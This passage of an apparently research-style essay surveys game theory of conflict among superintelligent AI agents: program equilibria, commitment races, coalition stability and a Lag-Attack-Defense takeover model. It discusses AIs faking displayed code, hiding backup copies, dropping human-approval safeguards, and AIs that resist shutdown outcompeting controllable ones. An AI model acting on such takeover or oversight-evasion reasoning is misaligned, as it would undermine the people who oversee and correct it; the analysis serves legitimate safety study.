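2. Logicians know how to construct a sentence S that refers to itself and means "if S has a proof, then X".
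3. Suppose S has a proof. Then the system can prove S, and by checking that proof it can also prove that S has one. Together these give a proof of X, and by step 1, X is true.
4. Step 3 established that if S has a proof, then X. But that is exactly what S means, so the system has now proved S.
5. Since S has a proof, X follows, and both programs hold back.

The same reasoning doesn't lead the FairBots to arm, because they act on a proof of peace and ignore proofs of war. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate without being copies of each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. Their PrudentBot also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against any program that always cooperates.

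A program that holds back unless it finds a proof that the other will arm seems more lenient than FairBot, but it can do worse. It never exploits anyone, yet when two of them meet, Löb's theorem leads both to arm, whereas it leads two FairBots to hold back. Critch and colleagues draw a warning from this for institutions that are at peace mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict betrayal. Making them transparent without first changing how they decide could start a conflict.

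Real programs can't search for proofs forever. Critch and colleagues show that the result still holds if each program considers only proofs up to some fixed length, as long as that limit is large enough. Trying every possible proof in alphabetical order would take far too long, but programs that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds on a method by Caspar Oesterheld that uses simulation instead. With a small probability, say 5 percent, the program holds back without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that holds back without simulating further, and every program above it does the same. A program that always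 arms would exploit this one 5 percent of the time and average a payoff of 1.2, much less than the 3 it could get from peace.

### Language models and readable strategies

AI agents can already play a rough version of these games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they also scrambled the other names in the code.

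Copies of one model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other and revised them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. Copies instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. The programs read each other's code most in the first round and later relied more on the history of play, because simple reciprocal strategies were nearly optimal in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a simulation where agent types with higher payoffs spread, a population of cooperators was stable in that game, and so was a population of deceivers. In a second game, about collecting coins on a grid, agents that only maximised their own payoff displaced both cooperators and deceivers. Because the games were repeated, these experiments are weak evidence about promises that agents have to keep on a single occasion.

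*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses plain-language documents instead of code. One player decides whether to share a sum equally or keep it all, and each player's document describes how they would make that decision. A language model reads both documents and applies the deciding player's strategy. In a tournament of nine strategies, the one that shared with exactly those who would share with it came first, and the two that ignored their partners, by always sharing or always keeping everything, came last.

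However, two of the cooperative strategies failed to cooperate with each other. One refused to share with players who were generous to exploiters, because such generosity rewards exploitation. The other treated every player as that player would treat someone unconditionally generous. Each rule classed the other strategy as an offender, so both took the money, although both rules protect cooperation.

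### Sharing secrets on conditions

Reading a rival's strategy doesn't necessarily reveal how strong the rival is, and the previous section showed how secrets about strength can cause wars. If agents can prove their strength safely, secrecy may break down without any special arrangement, through a process economists call unravelling. The strongest agents would reveal their strength to get better terms, so others would take silence as a sign of weakness. The next strongest would then reveal theirs, and so on.

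DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which a country can't prove its strength without also revealing a weakness. The country has a strong army but a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would attack the weak point if it knew the location, but wouldn't attack on a guess. Inspectors sent to assess the army would also find the weak point, so the country keeps them out. The rival may then underestimate the army and start a war.

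Conditional disclosure is one solution. Each agent submits a program that reveals its secrets only to a program that will reveal its own in return and do its part in a settlement. It punishes any program that would do otherwise. In the earlier bargaining example, a war with the tough version of B left A with 50 and B with 30. If B could prove its toughness without exposing itself to attack, they could settle on 60 and 40, leaving both 10 better off. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such programs. Any feasible settlement, including one that wastes nothing, can be an equilibrium if it gives each agent at least what it could expect while the others punished it.

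They also suggest that the agents could carry out the exchange by putting copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what both sides have agreed to release. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes everything inside it. No third party has to judge the dispute, but both agents have to trust the box.

### Building a joint successor

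Agents that merged, as described earlier, would not need to make promises to each other. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares two AIs to two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and worry about what the other side is hiding. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble making sure that people in the larger company serve its interests. A joint successor to two AIs would avoid that trouble, since it would maximise a weighted average of their utility functions.

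Dai argues that verification would be easier in a merger than in a trade, because each side can check the new AI while they build it rather than having to establish what an existing rival is running. Dai concludes that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Agents that can't merge but can modify themselves might all adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they did. That process could stop at two large groups, because no third party would be left to check the last step.

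The weights need to be chosen carefully because the successor may not divide resources in proportion to them. Suppose A and B have 100 units of resources between them, and the value each gets is proportional to the resources spent on its goal. A successor that gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4 would spend all 100 units on A's goal, because each unit adds more to the weighted total there, so B would not agree to it. If the value each gets instead grows with the logarithm of its resources, so that each extra unit matters less, the same weights produce a split of 60 to 40. Agents whose goals don't have diminishing returns would have to specify the division of resources in the successor directly.

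*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it apparently couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If merging gave agents an advantage, those under human control could be left out of the settlement.

### The case for peace

These abilities would deal with most of the causes of war described in the previous section. In the two-day example, B could submit a program that keeps paying A after B has grown stronger, so A would have no reason to attack. Agents could use a lottery to decide who gets an indivisible prize, with programs that bind them to accept the result. They could reveal their strength under conditional disclosure. If they wanted an agreement to outlast them, they could build a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

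Agents would also have a selfish reason to acquire these abilities, since nobody wants to make a deal with a partner they can't trust. All this makes a strong case that peace would be possible. For peace to be normal, the agents would also need to have these abilities in time and make compatible commitments.

### Is the code on display the code that runs?

A superintelligent agent could show its rival the code for a FairBot but run a different program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if neither player randomises and both can secretly change what their programs do, program equilibria produce only the outcomes that were already equilibria of the original game.

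Imperfect inspection can still help. Suppose an agent has a chance q of spotting that its rival's code is fake, and both arm if it does. In the arms game, a cheat expects 5(1 − q) + q, compared with 3 for honesty, so honesty is the better choice if inspection catches more than half of all fakes. If a successful betrayal were worth 100 instead of 5, because the cheat could seize everything its rival owned, inspection would have to catch about 98 percent.

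The best reply, from Dai, is that two agents that distrust each other's existing code can build a new program together, on machines that both have checked, and give it control of whatever the agreement covers. Either agent might still keep something back, for example by handing over all its known data centres and hiding a copy of itself somewhere else. How much that matters depends on how much damage a small hidden force could do. Superintelligence would improve both inspection and forgery, and there is no good evidence about which it would improve more.

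### Agents too complicated to read

Even an agent that has another agent's real code may not be able to work out what the other will do. Clifton suggests that this could be a permanent limit for very complex agents, such as civilisations of AIs. The only way to find out how willing they are to fight might be to run resource-intensive simulations of how they would behave in many hypothetical situations. Glass considers formal verification hopeless in practice when an opponent has written its program to defeat the check. In a 2013 tournament open to arbitrary programs, the programs received each other's code, but the top three ignored it and played randomly.

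Agents could respond by making themselves easier to read, and they would have a reason to in a population of programs like FairBot, which reward only the cooperation they can verify. Critch and colleagues note that an agent made of "spaghetti code" would get nothing from such programs, even if it intended to cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a modular design, in which an agent shows the code that governs its strategy and hides the code that contains its secrets. But other agents would need to know that nothing in the hidden code could override the visible code. DiGiovanni and Clifton also doubt that agents trained separately, with commitments buried in large neural networks, would understand each other unless their developers had coordinated in advance.

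Becoming readable could also be costly, because an agent that restricts itself to simple and readable strategies may perform worse at everything else.

### Before the agents can make such promises

AIs may become able to start a destructive war before they become able to prevent one. Clifton describes a slow transition in which early AIs can do great damage but can't yet design successors, examine a rival's inner workings or foresee conflicts well. Such AIs might not be much better than humans at keeping promises. Even those that knew how to make themselves transparent might delay doing so if the work took long enough for a rival to gain a decisive lead.

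Developers could try to shorten this period by building the necessary abilities into AIs early. Clifton warns that partial progress could make things worse, because an agent whose threats have become more credible may threaten more often. It might be safer to develop ways to verify peaceful promises before making all kinds of commitments easier.

This problem could persist even after a society of superintelligent agents has formed, because its members could inherit commitments from less wise predecessors. If an early AI programs itself and all its successors to punish a certain rival forever, a later version may understand that this is a mistake and still be unable to stop.

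### Commitment races

*Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, lists bargaining problems such as the game of Chicken among the causes of conflict that remain even when agents can make commitments and disclose information. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Similarly, two agents might want the same site for a power station, and each can yield or insist.

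| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A insists | 5, 1 | −20, −20 |

If A visibly makes itself unable to yield, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, B's best response is to yield and take 1. So each wants to commit first. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, each gets −20. An agent should insist if it thinks its rival is more than about 91 percent likely to yield. If each thinks the other is 95 percent likely to yield, both will insist.

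*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences are especially prone to races to commit first. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to threats they believe. Being first depends more on how little an agent has learned about its rivals than on when it commits. An agent that studies a rival's commitments before making its own may find that it has to submit to them. Agents therefore have a reason to commit early, before they have learned or thought much.

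In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each decide to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different definitions of bullying. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

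Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide, but B can use only 50 of them. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most each could get, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand about 117 units between them. Each sees the other as the bully, and they go to war even though both are following reasonable definitions of fairness.

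Kokotajlo argues that even superintelligent agents may not avoid this problem, because they may have made their commitments before they were wise enough to see it coming. Ruinous threats are fairly rare among humans, but that may not hold for AIs. An AI might be able to commit itself on a whim to seeking revenge for the rest of its life by editing its code, which a human can't do. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious.

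Another reason for hope is that committing first helps only if others notice. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight errors in observing the first move can eliminate the first mover's advantage. If B is already sure what A has done, B will dismiss any sign to the contrary as an error, so A gains nothing from an unexpected commitment. Doubts about whether a rival's code is genuine might therefore discourage races to commit first, but they would also undermine the peaceful promises that depend on reading that code.

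The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that the agents don't need to rush. Each can refuse to look at the other's commitment until it has made its own, and can back its demand with a limited penalty instead of a threat of total war. In the essay's example, each side demands 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 percent, plus half a percent of the pie for every percent by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent, so a small clash destroys 6 percent of the pie instead of all of it.

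Larger clashes destroy much more. If each side demanded 60 percent under the same kind of rule, each would end up with 20 percent. In the dispute over fairness, A would keep about 33 units and B about 17, so they would destroy half of what they were arguing over.

Within days of publishing the essay, its author found a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose an agent decides to yield to any rival that committed itself without knowing about this decision. Yielding to such a rival is better than fighting, and it doesn't encourage others to commit in the same way, since they wouldn't know about the decision either. But if agents reason this way, reckless early commitment can be advantageous after all. The limited penalties could still help agents that have already made slightly incompatible demands.

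Clifton suggests that agents could also agree on what to do when their commitments clash, such as bargaining a second time, and a third if that fails. This would help if the agents had made similar provisions, or had at least made commitments that allowed for them.

### Making a clash less costly

In 2021 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed the idea of safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. They call it safe if the parties can be sure of this without predicting how the game will go.

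Suppose A and B each leave the power station dispute to a representative, which could be a program. Before the representatives decide, A and B agree that if both representatives insist, each side will switch off a few of its own machines instead of fighting, and so lose 1 point rather than 20. The representatives must still choose as if each side would lose 20 points in a clash. Each outcome is then as likely as before, and the worst one is 19 points better for both. If the representatives would have clashed 5 percent of the time, A and B each gain 0.95 points on average, but they don't need to know how likely a clash is to see that the agreement is worth making.

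The main difficulty is getting the representatives to behave as before. A representative that cared about the true loss of 1 would insist whenever it thought its rival more likely than not to yield, instead of waiting until it was 91 percent sure, so clashes would become much more common. Each agent must therefore be able to see that the other's representative really treats the substitute like a war. As Clifton notes, the 2021 version of the proposal relies on strong abilities to commit and to disclose, so the objections about fake and unreadable code apply to it too.

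A related proposal, surrogate goals, is meant to make threats less harmful if they are carried out. Clifton gives the example of an AI designed to treat a threat to simulate clouds exactly like a threat against the things its overseer values. If someone then carries out a threat, the result is harmless simulated clouds. This works only if those making threats are as willing to target the surrogate as the things the overseer values.

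Neither proposal determines who gets the power station, so the agents would still have a reason to race for it. They would also have to adopt such a safeguard before making commitments that rule it out, but a commitment race rewards the agent that spends the least time thinking before it commits.

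## When does a balance of power last?

Agents that can't rely on one another's promises may still leave one another alone if none is strong enough to profit from an attack. This lasts only if a small advantage doesn't help much in a fight, or if the other agents can combine against whoever gains one.

### Anarchy as a kind of order

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer used "anarchy" for any arrangement in which participants take and defend resources with no authority over them. His examples include rival states, the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago, gold miners, claim jumpers and elephant seals. Each participant splits its effort between producing things from the resources it holds and fighting to keep or enlarge its holding. This split can settle into an equilibrium, so anarchy in this sense need not be chaotic.

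The model rests on a formula for contests between two agents, A and B:

A's odds of winning = (A's fighting effort ÷ B's fighting effort)^m

The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is. Suppose A puts in 60 units of effort and B puts in 40. A wins 55 percent of the time if m is 0.5, 60 percent if m is 1, and 98 percent if m is 10. On the Western Front in 1915, trenches and machine guns kept decisiveness low, so even a much larger army gained little ground. By 1940, tanks and aircraft had raised it.

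Hirshleifer argued that anarchy can last only if decisiveness is low enough. A simple example shows why. In each round, A and B divide 100 units of resources according to the formula. Both spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, so the richer agent has the larger army. A starts with 55 units, and the table shows how many it has after each round.

| Round | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
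|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 1 | 52.5 | 55 | 59.9 |
| 2 | 51.3 | 55 | 69.1 |
| 3 | 50.6 | 55 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 50.3 | 55 | 96.1 |

When m is below 1, A's lead shrinks until the two are equal. When m is above 1, each gain lets A make a larger one, and A soon owns almost everything.

Hirshleifer's other condition is that every participant has enough income to survive. If N equal agents each choose the level of fighting that leaves them the most for other uses, each devotes a fraction m(N − 1)/(N − m) of its resources to fighting. With m at 0.5, that is a third each for two agents and 47 percent each for ten, because in a larger group, others hold more of the total, so each agent has more to gain by fighting. If ten agents share 100 units equally, each has about 5.3 left after fighting. An agent that needs 5 units to keep running could survive in this group, but adding an eleventh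 agent would leave everyone with less than 5.

When these conditions fail, anarchy may give way to a hierarchy, or to a formless state that Hirshleifer called "amorphy".

It is hard to guess how decisive fighting among superintelligent agents would be. If an agent could break into a rival's data centres and use them in its next attack, a small lead would matter a great deal. Hidden backup copies would make fighting less decisive, since an agent that lost every machine its rivals knew about might still recover.

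The formula also implies that an agent that spends nothing on fighting loses everything to a rival that spends a single unit, which may not hold for such agents. Under this formula, total disarmament can never be an equilibrium. In a 1989 note, Hirshleifer discussed another family of formulas, in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio, so an unarmed agent keeps some chance of winning. If the prize is worth 100 units of effort and an extra unit never raises an agent's chance of winning by as much as one percentage point, neither side has any reason to arm.

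### Alliances that would turn on themselves

With three or more agents, the weaker ones can combine. In 2008 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked which groups would survive if nobody could make a binding promise. In their model each agent has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the power can remove everyone else. The survivors then face one another under the same rule. Each agent wants first to survive and then to hold as large a share of the remaining power as possible, so it prefers weak allies.

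Three agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 all survive, even though any two of them have more than half of the total of 12 and could remove the third. If agents 3 and 4 removed agent 5, agent 4 would have more than half of the remaining 7 and would remove agent 3. Agent 5 would do the same to either partner. The weaker member of every possible pair can foresee this, so it refuses to join.

Now add an agent with a power of 10, which makes the total 22. The newcomer falls just short of a majority and could win with any ally. But it would have more than half of the power in every alliance it joined, even one with two of the others, and could remove its allies after winning, so nobody will join it. The other three have 12 between them and already know that they can live together, so they remove the newcomer.

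The strongest agent loses here because of its strength. If it could cut its own power to 4.5 before the others moved, the agents with 3 and 4 would accept it as an ally and remove the agent with 5 instead. Human rulers seem to prefer weak allies for a similar reason. Dictators often give loyalists jobs that call for competence, which *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) explains as a survival strategy.

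The same reasoning implies that a group of agents with almost equal power is stable only at certain sizes. A pair is unstable, because the slightly stronger agent removes the other. A trio is stable, because any majority of it would be an unstable pair. Groups of four, five and six are unstable, because some stable trio within them has enough power to remove the rest. A group of seven is stable, because every majority of it has four to six members and would itself be unstable. The next stable size is fifteen, so in a population of twenty, the fifteen weakest agents would remove the five strongest and then leave one another alone.

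Making attacks harder does not always protect the weak. In the earlier example of agents with 3, 4 and 5 units of power, suppose better defences mean that a group needs more than two thirds of the power to remove the others. The agents with 4 and 5 have three quarters of the total, so they can still remove the agent with 3. Afterwards, the agent with 5 has only 56 percent of the remaining power, so it can no longer remove the agent with 4. Because the better defences make this alliance safe for both members, the agent with 3 is removed.

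Binding promises could do the same damage. If 3 and 4 could submit programs that committed them never to attack each other, they could safely remove 5. The agents in the original example are safe from pairs only because the two members of a pair can't trust each other, so an agreement between some agents may endanger the rest unless it covers them too.

Groups of three also appear in the theory of voting. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) examines which voting rules would survive if voters could use a rule to replace itself. For the kinds of preferences it fully analyses, only dictatorships, three-member oligarchies and what it calls quasi-dictatorships survive. In the proof, any change of rule that would benefit one member of a winning pair would harm the other, so the pair never votes for it together.

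### Buying off the attackers

Acemoglu and colleagues fix each agent's power in advance, but a threatened agent might be able to give some of its resources away. In 1989 the political scientists Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose analysed a balance-of-power game that allows this. States divide a fixed total of resources, and each state's share determines its military strength. A coalition with more than half of the resources can defeat the other states and take what they have. A state under threat can hand resources to one of its attackers.

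Suppose three agents have 3, 4 and 5 units, and the two weaker ones threaten the strongest. The strongest can give 2 units to the agent with 4, which leaves the three with 3, 6 and 3. Neither of the others would willingly give the recipient more, because it would then have a majority that it could use against them. With exactly half of the total, it can't defeat the other two together, and they can't defeat it, so the bargaining stops and all three survive.

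All the original agents remain, but the one that began with the most resources now has the same amount as the one that began with the least. Niou and colleagues called a system stable if no state disappears, so this one is stable in their sense. They used a stricter term, which doesn't apply here, for a system in which the division of resources doesn't change either.

The agent with a power of 10 fares better in their game than in the coalition model. When the other three threaten it, it can give 6 units to the agent with 5, which then holds 11 of the 22. The giver survives with 4. Small agents may fare worse. If three agents have 4 units each and a fourth has 1, any two of the larger ones already form a majority. The smallest never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, so the others have no reason to protect it.

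In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) asked whether competition and self-interest could ensure every state's survival without outside enforcement of agreements, or whether stability requires the trade and institutions that connect modern states. They found that competition was enough in at least one abstract model.

The result depends on the assumption that an agent's power changes only when someone takes it or gives it away. If power can also grow, an agent that holds exactly half would gain a majority by growing slightly faster than the others. Superintelligent agents that invent new technology and improve themselves would be very unlikely to grow at the same rate, and one of them might already be far ahead when the others appeared.

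### The agent that arrives first

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built the Lag-Attack-Defense model, which has two AIs, for this last case. Each AI goes through a "takeoff", which ends when it is pursuing its goals on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The lag is the time between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's. An attack permanently disempowers any rival that has not finished its defence.

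The leader can strike once its takeoff and its attack time have passed. The laggard is safe once the lag, its own takeoff and its defence time have passed. Both takeoffs take equally long, so that duration cancels out, and the leader becomes the only power if:

attack time < lag + defence time

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through two cases in which the three durations are uncertain and normally distributed. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, and the unit could be days.

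| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that one agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | almost 100% |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.3% |

In the top row, the leader strikes long before the laggard completes its takeoff. In the bottom row, the laggard's defence is ready after 18 days on average, 12 days before the attack.

A person who can't estimate the durations could still judge which is likely to be longest. The leader is certain to win if defending takes longer than attacking, or if the lag is longer than the attack time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months, an attack time of days and a defence time about half as long. In their example, this person assigns a 92 percent probability to at least one of these conditions holding, and so should expect a single winner with a probability of at least 92 percent.

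The inequality favours the attacker. A laggard that prepares its defence just as fast as the leader prepares an attack still loses, because it started later. Most of the model's eight assumptions also favour the attacker.

| Assumption | Does it favour the attacker? |
|---|---|
| Only the leader can attack, and only the laggard can defend | Slightly |
| Each does so as soon as it can | Yes, since a real leader might judge an attack too risky |
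| Each knows which of them is ahead | Yes |
| There are only two agents | Yes |
| An attack succeeds if, and only if, the target has no finished defence | In some cases, but it also makes a finished defence perfect |
| There is only one round | Mostly, because nobody can retaliate later, although a failed attacker can't try again |
| Neither sees what the other has decided | Probably, because the laggard gets no warning |
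| They can't settle the matter by bargaining | Yes |

### A leader that has to decide

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four assumptions. When the leader can choose, it weighs its chance of victory against the value of each outcome. Suppose victory is worth 100, leaving the laggard alone is worth 50, and a failed attack is worth 0. The leader should attack if it thinks it has more than an even chance of winning. If a failed attack is instead worth 45, a 10 percent chance is enough. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much the leader would lose by failing. Trade could increase that loss, because an agent that attacked and failed might lose a valuable partner.

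Letting each agent choose between attack and defence changes less than one might expect. A leader gains little from defending, since it would be about as well off if it attacked and failed as if it defended successfully. A laggard that attacks wins only if its lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time, and it has no protection in the meantime.

The calculation changes more when the agents don't know who is ahead. An agent might be sure that the gap is six months but think it is equally likely to be the leader or the laggard. Its estimated chance of victory then halves, and it has to allow for the possibility that its rival is already preparing to strike, so a defence becomes much more attractive.

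Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals' capabilities, but in Fearon's bargaining model, secrets about strength are a cause of war. They differ because the Lag-Attack-Defense model leaves out bargaining. Agents need to know how strong their rivals are if they can strike deals, but not knowing may make them safer if they can't. It would be unwise to keep AIs uncertain about each other's capabilities without first finding out whether they can strike deals.

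Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend leaving bargaining out. If the laggard makes concessions in return for peace today, the leader can accept them and attack tomorrow from a stronger position. This is the problem of promises during a shift in power. The argument is fair for AIs that cannot commit themselves to keeping a promise, but much weaker for agents that could verify one another's programs or merge. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that bargaining would favour a world with several powers, particularly if the agents had a lot to gain from trade.

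More agents also make an attack less attractive. Suppose a leader has a 92 percent chance of beating each of 19 rivals. If the chances are independent, it beats all of them only about 21 percent of the time. It must also spread its resources over more targets, and any survivor could retaliate. But the chances may not be independent if the rivals run on similar software. One flaw could then make all of them vulnerable at once, and the leader's chance of beating the whole group could be close to 92 percent.

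*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay on a world where humans control several superintelligences, concludes that humanity could survive if there were only a handful, controlled by a few governments. The two views are compatible, because a larger population makes it harder for one agent to conquer everyone but also contains more agents that might try, or that might do terrible damage in the attempt.

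### What sets the length of a lead

How much a head start matters depends on how much the leader can do in that time. Suppose two AIs are 60 days apart and both double their capability at the same steady rate. If each doubling takes 10 days, the leader is always 64 times as capable as its rival. If each doubling takes 180 days, the leader is only about 26 percent more capable. If instead each improvement makes the next one harder, the rival catches up as both slow down.

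The little evidence available suggests diminishing returns. Developers have to multiply the resources they use to train a language model each time they want to reduce its prediction errors by the same amount. Training a successor takes months, and building new chips and power stations takes longer. But this evidence is about AI systems that people build in data centres. An agent that could learn new skills as it worked, or rewrite the software around its neural network, would not have to wait for a new training run to improve.

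How quickly AI improves at each stage of the takeoff may matter too. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a project that takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach a crossover point, after which the AI drives most of its own progress, and three more to finish. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover point. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model none of this affects the outcome, because any finished defence stops any attacker. Bostrom's view seems more plausible here, because a defence that a much weaker agent designed in its first week would probably not hold for long against an agent that had been improved many times since.

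Competition between developers shortens the lag. The more projects there are, the more likely a rival is to be close behind the leader, unless capability advances in large, unpredictable jumps. Limits on resources also help the laggard. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of an attack that takes 100 units of time to prepare, a defence that takes 50 and a lag of 51. The leader wins because its attack is ready one unit before the laggard's defence. If scarcer resources made both preparations take 50% longer, the attack would be ready after 150 units and the laggard's defence after 126, so the laggard would be safe.

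But speeding up attack and defence equally helps whoever is ahead. In the example, if superintelligent agents could plan ten times faster, the attack would take 10 and the defence 5, while the lag might still be 51 because it depended on human engineers and chip factories.

If agents can use resources to grow faster, the largest one could pull away from the rest without attacking them. Human empires and companies often lose this advantage as they expand, because their officials start to pursue their own interests. An agent made up of copies that share the same goals and can pass their internal states directly to one another might grow far larger before it had this problem.

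The others would see this coming and could combine to stop it. Players of strategy games usually deal with a runaway leader this way, and European powers did much the same from the seventeenth century onwards. But the coalition has to act in time. If the agent with a power of 10 grows by 10 percent a month while the three others grow by 5 percent, it overtakes their combined strength after about four months. If they grew at the same rates each week, it would take about four weeks.

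### Attack and defence between machines

The offence-defence balance is how many resources or how much time an attack takes compared with defending against it. Among AIs, it would depend largely on computer security, since an agent that gained control of a rival's machines could shut the rival down, corrupt it or delete its copies.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect attackers to have the advantage when both sides invest little, but not necessarily when both invest a lot. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. The attacker gets in if it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. If the chance of finding each flaw is 1 percent, the attacker succeeds 63 percent of the time. At 50 percent, it is almost certain to succeed, but at 99.9 percent, it succeeds less than 10 percent of the time. Superintelligent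 agents could be good enough at finding flaws that attacks would rarely succeed, but as both sides improved, they would first pass through the range where attacks almost always succeed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is more pessimistic and argues that AI often favours the attacker. In computer security, its main reason is "patch lag", meaning that operators of critical infrastructure can leave software unpatched for years or even decades. Defenders have to close every hole because an attacker needs only one. The paper also cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American Cold War programme to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, which never produced an impenetrable shield despite heavy spending.

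The point about patches applies less to superintelligent agents than to humans. Frequently updated software is already much less affected by patch lag, and an agent that maintained its own code could repair a flaw as soon as it found one. The missile example applies better, because even an agent with perfect software would need buildings, cables and electricity, which a rival could bomb.

Relative speed may matter more than absolute speed, as *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds in a model of breaches. Suppose an intruder must get through five layers of defence before an alarm goes off. If the defender is three times as fast as the intruder, the intruder gets through each layer a quarter of the time, and through all five about once in a thousand attempts. If the two are equally fast, it gets through all five once in 32 attempts. Over 100 attempts, losing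 the speed advantage raises the chance of at least one breach from about 9 percent to 96 percent, and the defender would need ten layers to bring it back to 9 percent.

Defenders can also slow an intruder down by limiting the speed of data transfers, locking accounts after suspicious behaviour and requiring approval for risky actions. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* adds that AI may not make many attacks much faster, since programs already scan networks automatically and intruders often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. But waiting an hour for a human's approval would put an agent far behind faster rivals, so superintelligent agents might drop some of these protections.

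Recent AI systems can break into simulated company networks without human help, and researchers use similar systems to find flaws in important software so that maintainers can fix them. This is good evidence that AI makes both attack and defence easier, but poor evidence about which side would gain more when both are superintelligent, because nobody was actively defending the simulated networks.

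*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because small arsenals are then enough to keep the peace. As attacking gets easier, their welfare falls, but past some point it rises again. This result concerns the states' welfare, and a society could be richer when attacking is very easy while being less likely to keep all its members.

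### One power in the end, or many?

The argument for an eventual singleton is that a balance of power has to survive every new weapon, uneven burst of growth and quarrel among allies, while a singleton has to form only once. If Bostrom is right about surveillance and other security technology, a singleton may then be able to keep rivals from ever emerging. Even a small chance of collapse into a single power would almost certainly end a multipolar world eventually if it stayed the same every century. The agents might also form a singleton peacefully, by merging or by signing a treaty that none of them could break.

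But the risk might not stay the same. If the chance of collapse were 10 percent in the first century and halved each century after that, the multipolar world would have about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. So the disagreement is largely about whether, and how fast, the risk would fall.

A balance of power might last once the initial struggle was over, because the surviving agents would have finished their defences and learned who their allies were. If their growth slowed as they approached physical limits, any new lead over the others would be smaller. A coalition that had contained one ambitious agent could also contain the next. The agents wouldn't need to be equal, as long as the strongest couldn't defeat the others combined.

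However, coalitions in strategy games often harden over time into two nearly equal, permanently hostile blocs. Three agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 were safe because no two of them could trust each other. If 3 and 4 formed a permanent bloc, there would be only two players, with powers of 7 and 5, and in the coalition model the stronger would remove the weaker. Agents that remain free to change sides help preserve a balance, so very loyal alliances could end it.

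Distance might protect a multipolar world better than diplomacy does. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) considers war between civilisations around different stars. To escape retaliation, an attacker has to find and destroy every one of its victim's habitats. If the victim is 200 light years away, the attacker's information is 200 years old when it arrives, and a fleet travelling at nearly the speed of light needs another 200 years to get there. The victim therefore has at least four centuries to build new habitats and weapons. Retaliation is easier than the first attack because it only has to do damage, which doesn't require finding every habitat.

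Superintelligent agents that had settled around many stars could therefore be very hard to conquer. But they would first have to reach those stars. An agent that took most of the Sun's energy output, or stopped its rivals from launching, might secure nearly all of the reachable universe without defeating anyone on Earth. Its rivals could survive at home for a very long time, but their share of total resources would steadily shrink.

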